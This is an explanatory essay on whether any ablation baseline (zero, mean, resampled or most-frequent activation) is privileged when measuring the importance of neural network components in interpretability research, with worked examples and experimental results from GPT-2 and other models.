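# Whether any counterfactual baseline for neural network interventions is privileged

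## Removing a component means choosing what replaces it

Ablation is a standard experiment in neural network interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher replaces the numbers that one part of a network passes on with other values, called the baseline, then runs the rest of the computation and measures how much the output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the part matters for the behaviour under study. The network does not come with a baseline, so the researcher has to choose one, and the measured importance of the part can change with that choice. Researchers disagree over whether any baseline is better justified than the others.

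### Activations and how to overwrite them

A language model such as GPT-2 takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Most language models are transformers, which have a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum. It starts as the embedding, the vector that first represents the token, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back in.

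Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can copy information about a name near the beginning. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the stream. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 components at this level of detail. Researchers also intervene on single neurons and on learned features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained model identifies. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score per possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

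*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines M_A(x, a) as the result of running model M on input x with component A's ordinary activation, A(x), replaced by another value a. Components upstream of A compute their usual values, and later components compute theirs from whatever now reaches them. The change spreads after A because each later component receives a slightly different sum and adds a slightly different vector of its own.

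Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". The researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The manager" with the stored activation substituted in, and measures how much the scores of "is" and "are" shift. If the component carries grammatical number, the shift should favour "are". This procedure is called activation patching. Mueller uses "counterfactual" more broadly, for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, which covers every baseline in this debate.

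The notation M_A(x, a) requires a value for a, because later layers do arithmetic on the vector that reaches them and no vector means "no input". Dropping the component's term from the running sum is the same as adding zero, which is a value like any other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call zero arbitrary and warn that later components may rely on a component's average activation as a built-in offset. So "the model without this head" doesn't describe a computation until someone specifies the replacement.

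*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists five possible replacements for a component's activation: zero, the mean, an activation from another input, a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss, and the activation disturbed by random noise. Its main experiments use zero, although it acknowledges that nothing makes zero a neutral state for a component, and it reruns them with the mean as a check. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The procedures could differ on six choices, including the replacement value and which set of components to overwrite. Researchers can ablate the components under study and measure what the model loses (a removal test), or ablate everything else and measure what performance remains (a keep-only test). Both tests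 need a baseline, and a keep-only test needs one for nearly the whole network.

### The general measure

Most of these experiments fit one formula. Let D be the collection of inputs that make up the task, Q the distribution from which the replacement comes, and L some measure of the distance between two outputs. The importance of A is then

Δ(A; Q) = average of L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ), over x drawn from D and a drawn from Q.

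Where the outputs are probabilities, L is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The formula compares the altered model's outputs with the original model's, not with the correct answers. Li and Janson defend this with a hypothetical model that works out a near-optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Anyone scoring only against correct answers can ignore the noise, but an account of what the model does has to include it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure, the indirect effect, which is the value of an output metric in the ordinary run minus its value when the component takes an alternate activation. This definition also leaves open which alternate activation to use.

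Everything in dispute here sits in Q.

| Baseline | What Q supplies | Depends on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, every time | No |
| Mean ablation | the average of A over a chosen set of inputs | No |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), with x′ drawn at random from a chosen distribution | No |
| Matched counterfactual | A(x′), with x′ differing from x only in the respect under study | Yes |
| Noise | A(x) plus a random disturbance | Yes |

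A mean or resampled activation depends on a reference distribution, which is a set of inputs and the weight given to each. A researcher who chooses "the mean" must still choose which inputs to average over and how to weight them.

The last column separates what Li and Janson call total ablations, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the input x, from partial ablations, in which it is not. A total ablation removes all the information the component passes on about the input, while a partial one may leave much of it in place. For example, an activation taken from "The managers" can still carry the information that the sentence is about managers. A researcher who wants to isolate grammatical number would want to keep that information, but one who wants to silence the component would need to remove it.

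### Two components and a reversed ranking

Different replacements can give different measures of importance even in a very simple network. Suppose the network's output is a single number, the sum of its components' contributions (a linear readout), and let L be the squared difference between the original and altered outputs. Component A contributes 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. Component B contributes −2 on half and 2 on the other half. Replacing A's contribution on input x, A(x), with a value a shifts the output by a − A(x), and the importance of A is the average square of that shift.

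Zero ablation shifts the output by 9 or 11 in size for A, so the average squared shift is the average of 81 and 121, which is 101. For B the shift is always 2 in size, so the average squared shift is 4. Mean ablation replaces A with its mean of 10, which always shifts the output by 1 and gives an average of 1. It replaces B with its mean of 0, which gives 4 again. Resample ablation draws the replacement from the same inputs, so half the time it picks the original value and the output doesn't change. The other half of the time, the output shifts by 2 for A and by 4 for B, so the average squared shifts are 2 and 8.

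| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A (9 or 11) | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Component B (−2 or 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes A about twenty-five times as important as B. The other two make B four times as important as A.

The general forms show where the reversal comes from. Let a component have mean μ and variance σ², and replace it with a constant c. The average squared shift is

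σ² + (μ − c)².

Suppose a component's output has mean μ and variance σ², and the score is the expected squared change in that output when it is replaced. Replacing it with a constant c gives a score of σ² + μ² when c = 0 (zero ablation) and σ² when c = μ (mean ablation). Resample ablation replaces the output with an independent draw from the component's own distribution. The difference between two such draws has mean zero and variance 2σ², so the score is 2σ². Component A has μ = 10 and σ² = 1, so it scores 101 under zero ablation, and 100 of that comes from its mean, which does not vary with the input.

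*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing that head could severely damage the model even though the head's output does not depend on the input. In the small transformer the paper studies, mean ablation in the first layer raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, similarly splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study deliberately uses zero ablation as an aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely, and concludes from a large effect only that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

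A matched counterfactual can change the scores again, depending on how the pairs are built. If the paired input always flips a component's value, A scores 4 and B scores 16, but if it leaves A's value unchanged, A scores 0 regardless of its mean and variance.

The arithmetic is a limited guide to real networks. In the example, resampling always does exactly twice as much damage as the mean, so the two always produce the same ranking, and zero never does less damage than the mean. Both facts depend on the linear readout and the squared loss. Li and Janson show that under those conditions the mean is also the constant that harms the output least; in a strongly nonlinear network, it can be an arbitrarily poor replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to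 their means, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The example proves that a ranking can flip even in a very simple network, but only experiments can determine which baseline does more damage in GPT-2.

### The indirect object task

Many of those experiments use the same task, which Wang and colleagues introduced to study GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The rule is simple (give the name that appears only once), the answer is one token, and a program can generate any number of prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

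They scored the model mainly by logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Both figures compare only the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

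The replacements come from a second set of prompts, which uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in an example from Miller and colleagues: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The sentences are still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and no single continuation is correct. Wang and colleagues averaged over these three-name prompts because an average over the original prompts would have preserved the useful information that one of the names is repeated. With this setup they identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of components that carries out the task. They assessed it with a keep-only test, which replaced the heads outside the circuit with their three-name averages.

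The task has stayed popular partly because it makes the options concrete. To ablate a head that copies a name to the end of the sentence, a researcher can replace its activation with zero, its average over original prompts, its average over three-name prompts, its activation on another original prompt, or its activation on the three-name version of the same prompt. All five count as ablating the head, and Li and Janson find that a typical component's score on this task changes several-fold depending on the baseline.

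### What "privileged" could mean

A baseline is privileged if it is correct for reasons other than convention. People who disagree about whether such a baseline exists often have different claims in mind.

The most ambitious claim is universal, holding that one baseline gives a component's true importance regardless of the question being asked. If that is right, one of the numbers 101, 1 and 2 is the importance of component A and the other two are wrong. Explicit defenders are hard to find. Li and Janson come closest when they call their loss-minimising constant "in a certain sense, a canonical choice", but they mean canonical for measuring importance, and they concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is correct. The universal claim is more common as an unstated assumption. A paper that calls a head "important" and leaves the replacement in an appendix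 needs something like it for "important" to have a definite meaning.

A more modest claim is that no baseline is right for all purposes, but that one is right once the question is stated. Li and Janson argue this way. They ask how well the model could have done at best on a task without the component, and derive the replacement from that question. Mueller and colleagues match methods to purposes more loosely. To find components that respond to singular versus plural, they recommend a pair of inputs that differ only in grammatical number. To find out whether a task needs any of the information in a component, they recommend a replacement that doesn't depend on the input, and they consider the mean more principled than zero. Paired inputs turn up few irrelevant components but miss many that the task needs, while input-independent replacement misses fewer but turns up more irrelevant ones.

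Another view is that the choice is a convention, like measuring altitude from sea level. One convention can be better than another because it takes less compute or because laboratories share it and can compare results. But a group that uses the mean and reports 1 and 4 has not discovered a fact that another group, reporting 101 and 4, has missed.

Miller and colleagues reject the universal claim. They argue that the ablation helps determine which task a circuit has to perform, and they decline to prescribe one correct method. Their view is compatible with either of the other two positions, though their call for more precise claims about circuits fits better with the idea that the question being asked can determine the baseline.

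Whether a question can determine the baseline depends on how much it specifies before anyone mentions a replacement. The question "How much does the output depend on the way A varies from input to input?" does not mention a baseline, but it rules out 101 as an answer, since most of that figure comes from a constant. It does not decide between 1, from mean ablation, and 2, from resample ablation, because both methods respond only to variation in the example. With a linear readout, the two results differ by a factor of two and the ranking of components stays the same. In a nonlinear network, the choice between the two methods can change which component ranks highest.

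## Zero as the absence of a component

Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, and in a transformer it can naturally be read as removing the component. Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, so one that adds zero has the same effect as one that is absent.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this equivalence to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts that one task needs. If zeroing a head does little harm, they can remove it, which saves 196,608 weights. Replacing the head with its mean output saves the same weights, but the model must still add a constant vector. They also cite McGrath and colleagues' earlier suggestion that zero ablation is a gold standard for interpretability.

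For a single attention layer, let hᵢ be the short vector that head i computes and Wᵢ the matrix that converts it to the width of the residual stream. Apart from any fixed bias, the layer's output is

a = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ,

where each gate ξ equals 1 in the ordinary model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates head i by setting ξᵢ to 0. The weights stay as they were.

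To remove head i, the zero must be applied before the attention layer mixes its heads together. Zeroing the block of the layer's output that seems to belong to head i erases a slice of every head and leaves most of head i intact. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two procedures on a copying task. Their per-head effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

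### What zero is good for

Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, which matters most on open-ended tasks. In the indirect object task, every prompt follows a template, so there is an obvious set of inputs to average over. *Thinking Sparks!* deals with competition mathematics, where prompts vary in length, content and how far the reasoning has progressed. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the study mean-ablated five heads associated with reasoning and, separately, five associated with the base model. Ablating either set cut the score on AMC, a benchmark of competition problems, from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups, the study used zero ablation for its main experiments. It does not claim that zero is the "uniquely correct operator" for estimating a head's effect.

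That caution is warranted, because zero removes a head's mean along with its deviation, and a large drop could come from either. The pilot is also a weak reason to prefer zero, because the two groups of heads may matter about equally, and zeroing could separate them only because their mean outputs differ. Zeroing heads from a trivia circuit in the same model reduced the scores on all four of the study's reasoning benchmarks to 0. Those heads may compute something that every task needs, or they may supply an offset that later layers expect, and zero ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

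A reader commenting on the work of Miller and colleagues makes another argument for zero. The commenter holds that a clear enough question has a correct ablation, and that zero is correct when the question is how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. This is plausible, since someone rebuilding the behaviour starts with an empty residual stream and has to account for everything added to it, including constants.

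García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a similar test, and replacing components with their means worked better than replacing them with zeros. In one task, the model had to supply the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Pruning with zeros could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Pruning with means produced a model that was 33% smaller, kept just two attention heads and all the MLP layers, and got every validation example right. A constant vector in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers, less than half a percent of the weights in the head it replaces. A builder who can add a constant with so few numbers has little reason to keep a whole head to supply it. So zero is the right baseline for the from-scratch question only when the builder may keep or delete components but add nothing. Even then, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that removing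 interfering heads can raise a keep-only score.

Zero has a different kind of support when the component is a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training pushes most of the strengths f to exactly zero on any given input. Setting a feature's strength to zero therefore gives it the value it already has on most inputs. Mueller calls zero ablation generally unprincipled but makes an exception for units like these, whose default value is zero.

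### The same network with a different origin

Heads and MLP layers have no such default. For example, mean and resample ablation both give Nanda's head that always adds 100 an importance of 0, while zero ablation gives it 10,000 with a linear readout and squared loss.

It is not enough to answer that the head really does add 100 and that the score correctly records its loss, because a component's contribution can change without changing the network's output. Component A from the earlier example contributes 9 or 11. If we rebuild the network so that A contributes 10 less and add a constant 10 immediately downstream, A contributes −1 or 1. The rest of the network still receives 9 or 11, so the output is the same as the original's on every input.

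Zeroing the rebuilt component always shifts the output by 1, so its zero-ablation score is 1. Its mean is now 0, so mean ablation still shifts the output by 1, and the resample score doesn't change either.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as first built (9 or 11) | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| A with 10 moved downstream (−1 or 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There is nothing special about 10. If the rebuild moves a constant k out of the component, the zero-ablation score becomes

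σ² + (μ − k)²,

which can take any value from σ² upwards. Choosing k = −90 makes A contribute 99 or 101 and gives it a score of 10,001. The ranking moves too: component B scores 4, so A is far more important than B in the first version of the network and less important in the second.

The mean and resample scores would stay put even in a nonlinear network. Both methods take their replacement from the component's own activations, so when the component shifts by k, the replacement shifts by k as well, and the constant downstream cancels the difference. Zero stays where it is. (Zero does survive other kinds of rewriting. Rotating or rescaling the coordinates of an activation leaves the zero vector in place, and only a shift moves it.)

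How much this matters depends on whether a good measure should give the same answer for both networks. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, report a criterion from Jacovi and Goldberg that explanations should not change between functionally equivalent models. Taken literally, the criterion is too strict, because a lookup table and a working algorithm can give identical answers, and a good account of their internals ought to distinguish them. But the case against zero requires only a weaker principle. Moving 10 out of A leaves every later component with the same inputs and outputs on every ordinary run. It changes only which part of the network stores a constant, so a hundredfold change in importance is hard to justify.

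### Value biases in real models

Real models contain constants that someone can move in exactly this way. An attention head computes a value vector for each token, then takes a weighted average of those vectors. In GPT-2, every value vector includes a fixed term b_V, called the value bias. If αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is what the head reads at position j, the head's output at position i is

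Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(xⱼW_V + b_V)W_O = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼW_V)W_O + b_V W_O.

The last term can be moved outside the sum because the attention weights add up to one. It is the same vector at every position of every input, whatever the head attends to.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a documentation page for an interpretability library, describes how to move this term. The library adds every head's b_V W_O to the output bias of the whole attention layer:

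new b_O = old b_O + Σₕ b_V,ₕ W_O,ₕ.

According to the documentation, it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with, because the heads' outputs are added together. The option is on by default in the function that prepares a model's weights. Zeroing a GPT-2 head after this preparation removes only the first term of the head's output, while zeroing the same head in the original weights also removes b_V W_O. The two unablated models compute the same function, and mean and resample ablation would give the head the same scores in both, but its zero-ablation scores can differ.

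Constants other than value biases can also be moved. Elhage and colleagues point out that you can always simulate a model with biases using one without them, by adding a dimension to the stream that always equals one and moving the biases into the weights. TransformerLens can also fold the bias of LayerNorm, the normalising step before each attention layer, into the value biases, which it creates if the model has none.

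Recent language models mostly omit value biases because the biases don't improve performance, according to a textbook quoted in the blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d* (2026). The folding argument also requires the attention weights to sum to one. This condition fails in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, where a learned "sink" can absorb part of the attention.

However, dropping the bias doesn't guarantee a mean of zero, because a head that always attends to the same uninformative token will output nearly the same vector every time. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* folds away the value biases of a small transformer and still finds first-layer heads that behave like a bias.

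An informal post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes how such a constant might mislead a researcher. Its author was looking for the attention head that drives a particular sparse feature. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the author had half drafted a write-up of the connection before trying mean ablation, which raised the activation by 7%. This is a single case, and the author did not try resampling, but one would expect these results if the head mostly supplied a constant.

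Repeating the zero-ablation experiment on new data would not expose the problem. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the corrected zero-ablation rankings of 144 heads on two separate sets of examples had a rank correlation of 0.974. This is good evidence against sampling noise, but a head that ranks highly because of its constant will do so in both sets, since the constant is the same in each.

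### Two replies

Defenders of zero can say that supplying the constant is part of what a component does. If later layers depend on the 10 that A supplies, removing A takes away something the network needs, and a measure that ignores this is incomplete. There is some evidence that these constants matter. *Role of bias terms in dot product attention* argues, from experiments on language tasks, that the value bias plays a more prominent role than the bias on queries, the vectors a head uses to decide where to attend.

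The reply shows that a model may need the constant, but not that the constant belongs to one head rather than to the layer's output bias. Zero ablation counts the constant towards the head's importance, which is justified only if the constant belongs to that head. The reply is stronger when limited to a particular set of weights. In the file that OpenAI released, the value bias is stored with the head, so deleting everything stored with the head also deletes the bias.

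The other reply is that zero might not be an arbitrary baseline for a network trained with dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Such a network has therefore often run with some of its activations set to zero.

Dropout differs from zero ablation because it usually zeroes individual numbers rather than a whole component. A head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers, and at a dropout rate of 10%, the chance of zeroing all 64 at once is 1 in 10⁶⁴. Standard dropout also scales up the remaining numbers to keep the average contribution the same. Component A would still contribute 10 on average during training, whereas zero ablation reduces its contribution to 0.

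Dropout on attention weights comes closer to zero ablation, because a head that puts all its attention on one token will occasionally lose its entire output at that position. But zero ablation sets the head's output to zero at every position of every input, which is much further from anything in training. The reply would be stronger for a network whose training had switched off whole heads, and it doesn't apply to one trained without dropout.

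### Where the case survives

The re-expression argument is much weaker against sparse features, because sparsity picks out zero as the origin. Someone could subtract 10 from a feature's strength and add ten times its direction to the autoencoder's fixed vector without changing the reconstruction. But the feature's strength would then be −10 instead of 0 on most inputs, which the training objective discourages.

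For a feature that is rarely active, the choice between zero and the mean makes almost no difference. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, and a linear readout gives it a weight of 1. The mean squared change in the output is 0.25 under zero ablation and 0.2475 under mean ablation. Zero ablation also has the advantage of changing nothing on the 99 inputs where the feature is already off. These points don't apply to a feature that is active on most inputs.

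Zero is also a harmless baseline for other components whose mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units that respond to grammatical errors and compared the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were often significantly different from zero in GPT-2 and around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ in the other models. Agreement in those other models is almost automatic, since replacing an activation with 0.0001 is almost the same as replacing it with 0.

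Zeroing attention heads can have nearly the same effect as replacing their outputs with the mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. But a researcher has to measure the mean to know that zero is safe in such a case, which makes zero less convenient.

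Small effects under zero ablation are easier to interpret than large ones. With a linear readout, the score under zero ablation is σ² + μ², so a score near zero means the component's variation and its constant are both negligible. A small effect under mean ablation leaves the constant untested. Kadem and Zheng describe an early example in which Michel and colleagues zeroed each of the 144 heads in BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed little. Redundancy is the main caveat, because two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable while the other is present.

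Zero is the right baseline for someone who plans to delete a component from a particular model and put nothing in its place. The re-expression argument doesn't count against this use, because the question is about one stored set of weights, and moving a bias elsewhere before the deletion would be a different plan. For example, an engineer deciding which heads to cut from GPT-2 can zero them to see how the model will behave without them.

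## The component's average activation

Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation gives the same score wherever a network stores its constants. Supporters of the mean also argue that a neutral value should be typical of the model's own activity, and that the average is the obvious candidate.

Mean ablation keeps a component's average activation, μ, and deletes only the deviation from it. Wang and colleagues describe this as removing information that varies across the reference distribution, such as which name a head outputs, while keeping information that is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

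Suppose a researcher wants to find the sparse features that a model uses to complete Python code. One feature has an activation of 5 on every prompt and indicates only that the text is Python. Its average over the task is also 5, so mean ablation doesn't change it and the researcher leaves it out of the circuit. Zero ablation would switch it off, so the researcher would have to keep it, along with every other feature that the prompts share. Researchers who build circuits from sparse features prefer the mean because they want only the features that vary between prompts.

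Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input has no effect, and an average taken at each position would have none either. They conclude that the connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task.

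Keeping the constants matters most in keep-only tests, which overwrite most of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such a test, which ablated connections between components. When 71–95% of the connections were set to zero, models with at least 410 million parameters got less than 0.4% of answers right. When the connections were set to their means instead, accuracy was between 14% and 68%.

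### Which average

"Mean ablation" refers to several procedures, because the average can be taken over different sets of inputs. Li and Janson define it as using the average over the task's own prompts, and call an average over altered prompts a counterfactual mean. For an attention head that carried every kind of information relevant to the indirect object task, the options would differ roughly as follows.

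| Average over | Information that survives | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| General text | what nearly all text has in common | that a name comes next, that one name occurs twice, which names |
| Original task prompts | that a name comes next, that one name occurs twice | which names |
| Three-name prompts | that a name comes next | that one name occurs twice, which names |

The choice of dataset can undo the advantage that the Python example illustrates. If one in fifty prompts of general text is Python, and the feature is off everywhere else, its general average is 0.1. Replacing 5 with 0.1 almost switches the feature off, so it has to stay in the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommended mean ablation for finding the circuit that picks which name to output when the model is about to output one. A commenter raised this problem, noting that a mean over web text should behave much like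 zero, so "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

What counts as "general text" depends on the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. They froze each component outside the circuit at its mean activation over the pretraining data. That data was all Python code, so the mean would still carry the information that the text is Python.

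The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the work on models trained on short stories. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than the pretraining mean, so the author used zero. Some of the resulting circuits misdescribed the model. In one, a head attended evenly to the whole sentence, while in the full model it attended strongly to a name. The author concluded that the mean might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes with the mean and about 10 with zero. The post does not test that suggestion, but its results are a good reason not to choose a baseline by the size of the circuits it produces.

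Researchers must also decide whether to average each token position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does so, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads in GPT-2 small, pools all the positions of 96 prompts. Suppose a head adds 20 at the last token of every ten-token prompt and 0 at the other nine. The averages by position are also 20 and 0, so replacing the head's output with them changes nothing. The pooled average is 2, so replacing the output with it removes 18 at the last token and adds 2 at each of the others. The head then looks important even though its output never depends on the prompt.

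Averaging by position works only if each position plays the same role in every prompt. The same position can hold a subject in one sentence template and a verb in another, so Wang and colleagues average within each template. Ordinary text has no templates, so *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* averages only over the last tokens of grammatical sentences.

### An average the component never takes

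*Causal scrubbing*, which proposes testing explanations with activations from other inputs, argues in an appendix that the mean may not be a plausible activation. For instance, component A from the earlier example contributes either 9 or 11, so its mean of 10 never occurs.

Suppose the network's output is now (a − 10)², where a is A's contribution. The output is 1 on every input, since 9 and 11 are equally far from 10. Replacing a with its mean, 10, changes the output to 0. Resampling gives 9 or 11, so the output stays at 1. Measured by the squared difference in output, A scores 1 under mean ablation and 0 under resample ablation. Mean ablation shows an effect even though the output is the same whether A contributes 9 or 11.

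The example also shows a gap in the argument that the mean keeps what is constant. A's distance from 10 is the same on every input, and the output depends only on that distance, yet averaging destroys it. An average preserves a constant only if the constant is a fixed part of the activation, added to the part that varies. For example, if a head's activations for different names share a common part, their average still carries the information that the head outputs a name. If the activations have the same length but point in directions that cancel out, their average is close to zero and that information is lost.

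For any output f(a) that depends on a single component, the score under mean ablation is

variance of f(a) + (average of f(a) − f(μ))².

The variance is the part of the score that comes from the component's variation. The squared term comes from the difference between the average output and the output at the average activation. It is zero when f is linear, but here it accounts for the whole score. Resample ablation gives exactly twice the variance, with no squared term. In this setting, then, using the mean can overstate but not understate the importance of a component's variation.

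With several components, mean ablation can also have the opposite effect, making a component the model uses seem irrelevant. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but switches to a backup, M3, when dropout sets M2 to zero. If M2's average is also zero, mean ablation triggers the backup and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls. The appendix calls the example somewhat unrealistic. The result under mean ablation is also partly right, because the model can do almost as well without M2, even though it ordinarily uses it.

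Setting a module to its mean activation can also distort scores based on correct answers if the module never actually takes that value. The appendix describes a model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when one module is set to its mean. Ablating that module seems to harm performance on inputs where the model already guesses too high and to help on inputs where it guesses too low, even if the module is irrelevant to both.

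The mean often falls outside the component's usual range, because a vector of many numbers is rarely close to its mean even when each number is often close to its own. If a head's activation consists of 64 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, it typically lies about 8 units from its mean and almost never within 5. Whether that distance affects the output depends on how later layers respond to it.

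### Output at the mean and mean output

Another commenter on the post by Miller and colleagues asked whether there is any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resample ablation with less compute. Miller and colleagues replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just replace one activation with another. They added that one reason to use the mean is that a resampled activation biases the model towards some particular wrong answer.

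The commenter had been imagining a procedure in which a researcher runs the model once for every possible replacement and averages the outputs. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit receives its ordinary information x and everything else takes the replacement y. This procedure computes the average of f(x, y) over all y, while mean ablation computes f(x, average of y). The commenter regarded both mean ablation and a single resampled run as attempts to approximate the average output with less compute.

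A single resampled run is noisy but correct on average, so the error shrinks as the researcher averages more runs. Using more prompts to estimate the mean activation may not remove the error in mean ablation, because the result settles on f(x, average of y), which may differ from the resampling average. In the squared example, averaging resampled runs gives 1 and mean ablation gives 0. For a smooth readout, the difference is roughly half the curvature times the variance of y, which here is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. The mean is therefore a good substitute for resampling when later layers are nearly linear over the range of the activations, but can be a poor one otherwise.

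The result also depends on whether the researcher averages the outputs or the scores. Li and Janson describe a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. It gives all its probability to the first label for one input and to the second label for the other. Averaging its outputs over both activations gives each label 50%, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.69 from the original output. If the researcher scores each run separately, any run with the other input's activation gives the right label a probability of zero, which makes both that run's divergence and the average score infinite. Resample ablation, as researchers normally define it, averages the scores.

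The difference shows up in a test of a circuit that the language model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues report 33% accuracy with mean ablation, which they attribute to random guessing, and 0% with resample ablation, which they attribute to the model being pushed towards a different sport. Their explanation of the 0% is convincing, but the 33% is ambiguous, because a model that always named the same sport would also score a third if the three sports were equally common. Mean ablation may have left the model with no preference among the sports or with a fixed preference for one.

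### The most frequent value

One alternative to an average that never occurs is the value that occurs most often. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* and called it peak ablation. They sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement. They hypothesized that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from that value as relevant features appear. Any constant would remove the neuron's information, but a constant far from the default would also add noise.

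They tested the idea on two language models, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, as well as RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing words, and ViT, an image classifier. They replaced randomly chosen neurons in the attention heads, in steps of 10%, until they had replaced them all. They repeated this with three random selections and measured performance on 100,000 tokens of text or 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct for three of the models, and its column headings give the share of neurons replaced.

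| | Mistral, 50% | ViT, 50% | RoBERTa, 50% | RoBERTa, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 60.05 | 80.32 | 73.04 | 73.04 |
| Peak | 51.30 | 47.72 | 52.55 | 6.37 |
| Mean | 49.71 | 48.65 | 51.10 | 10.46 |
| Zero | 48.03 | 48.65 | 48.69 | 11.20 |
| Best resampling | 27.01 | 39.29 | 24.83 | 7.55 |

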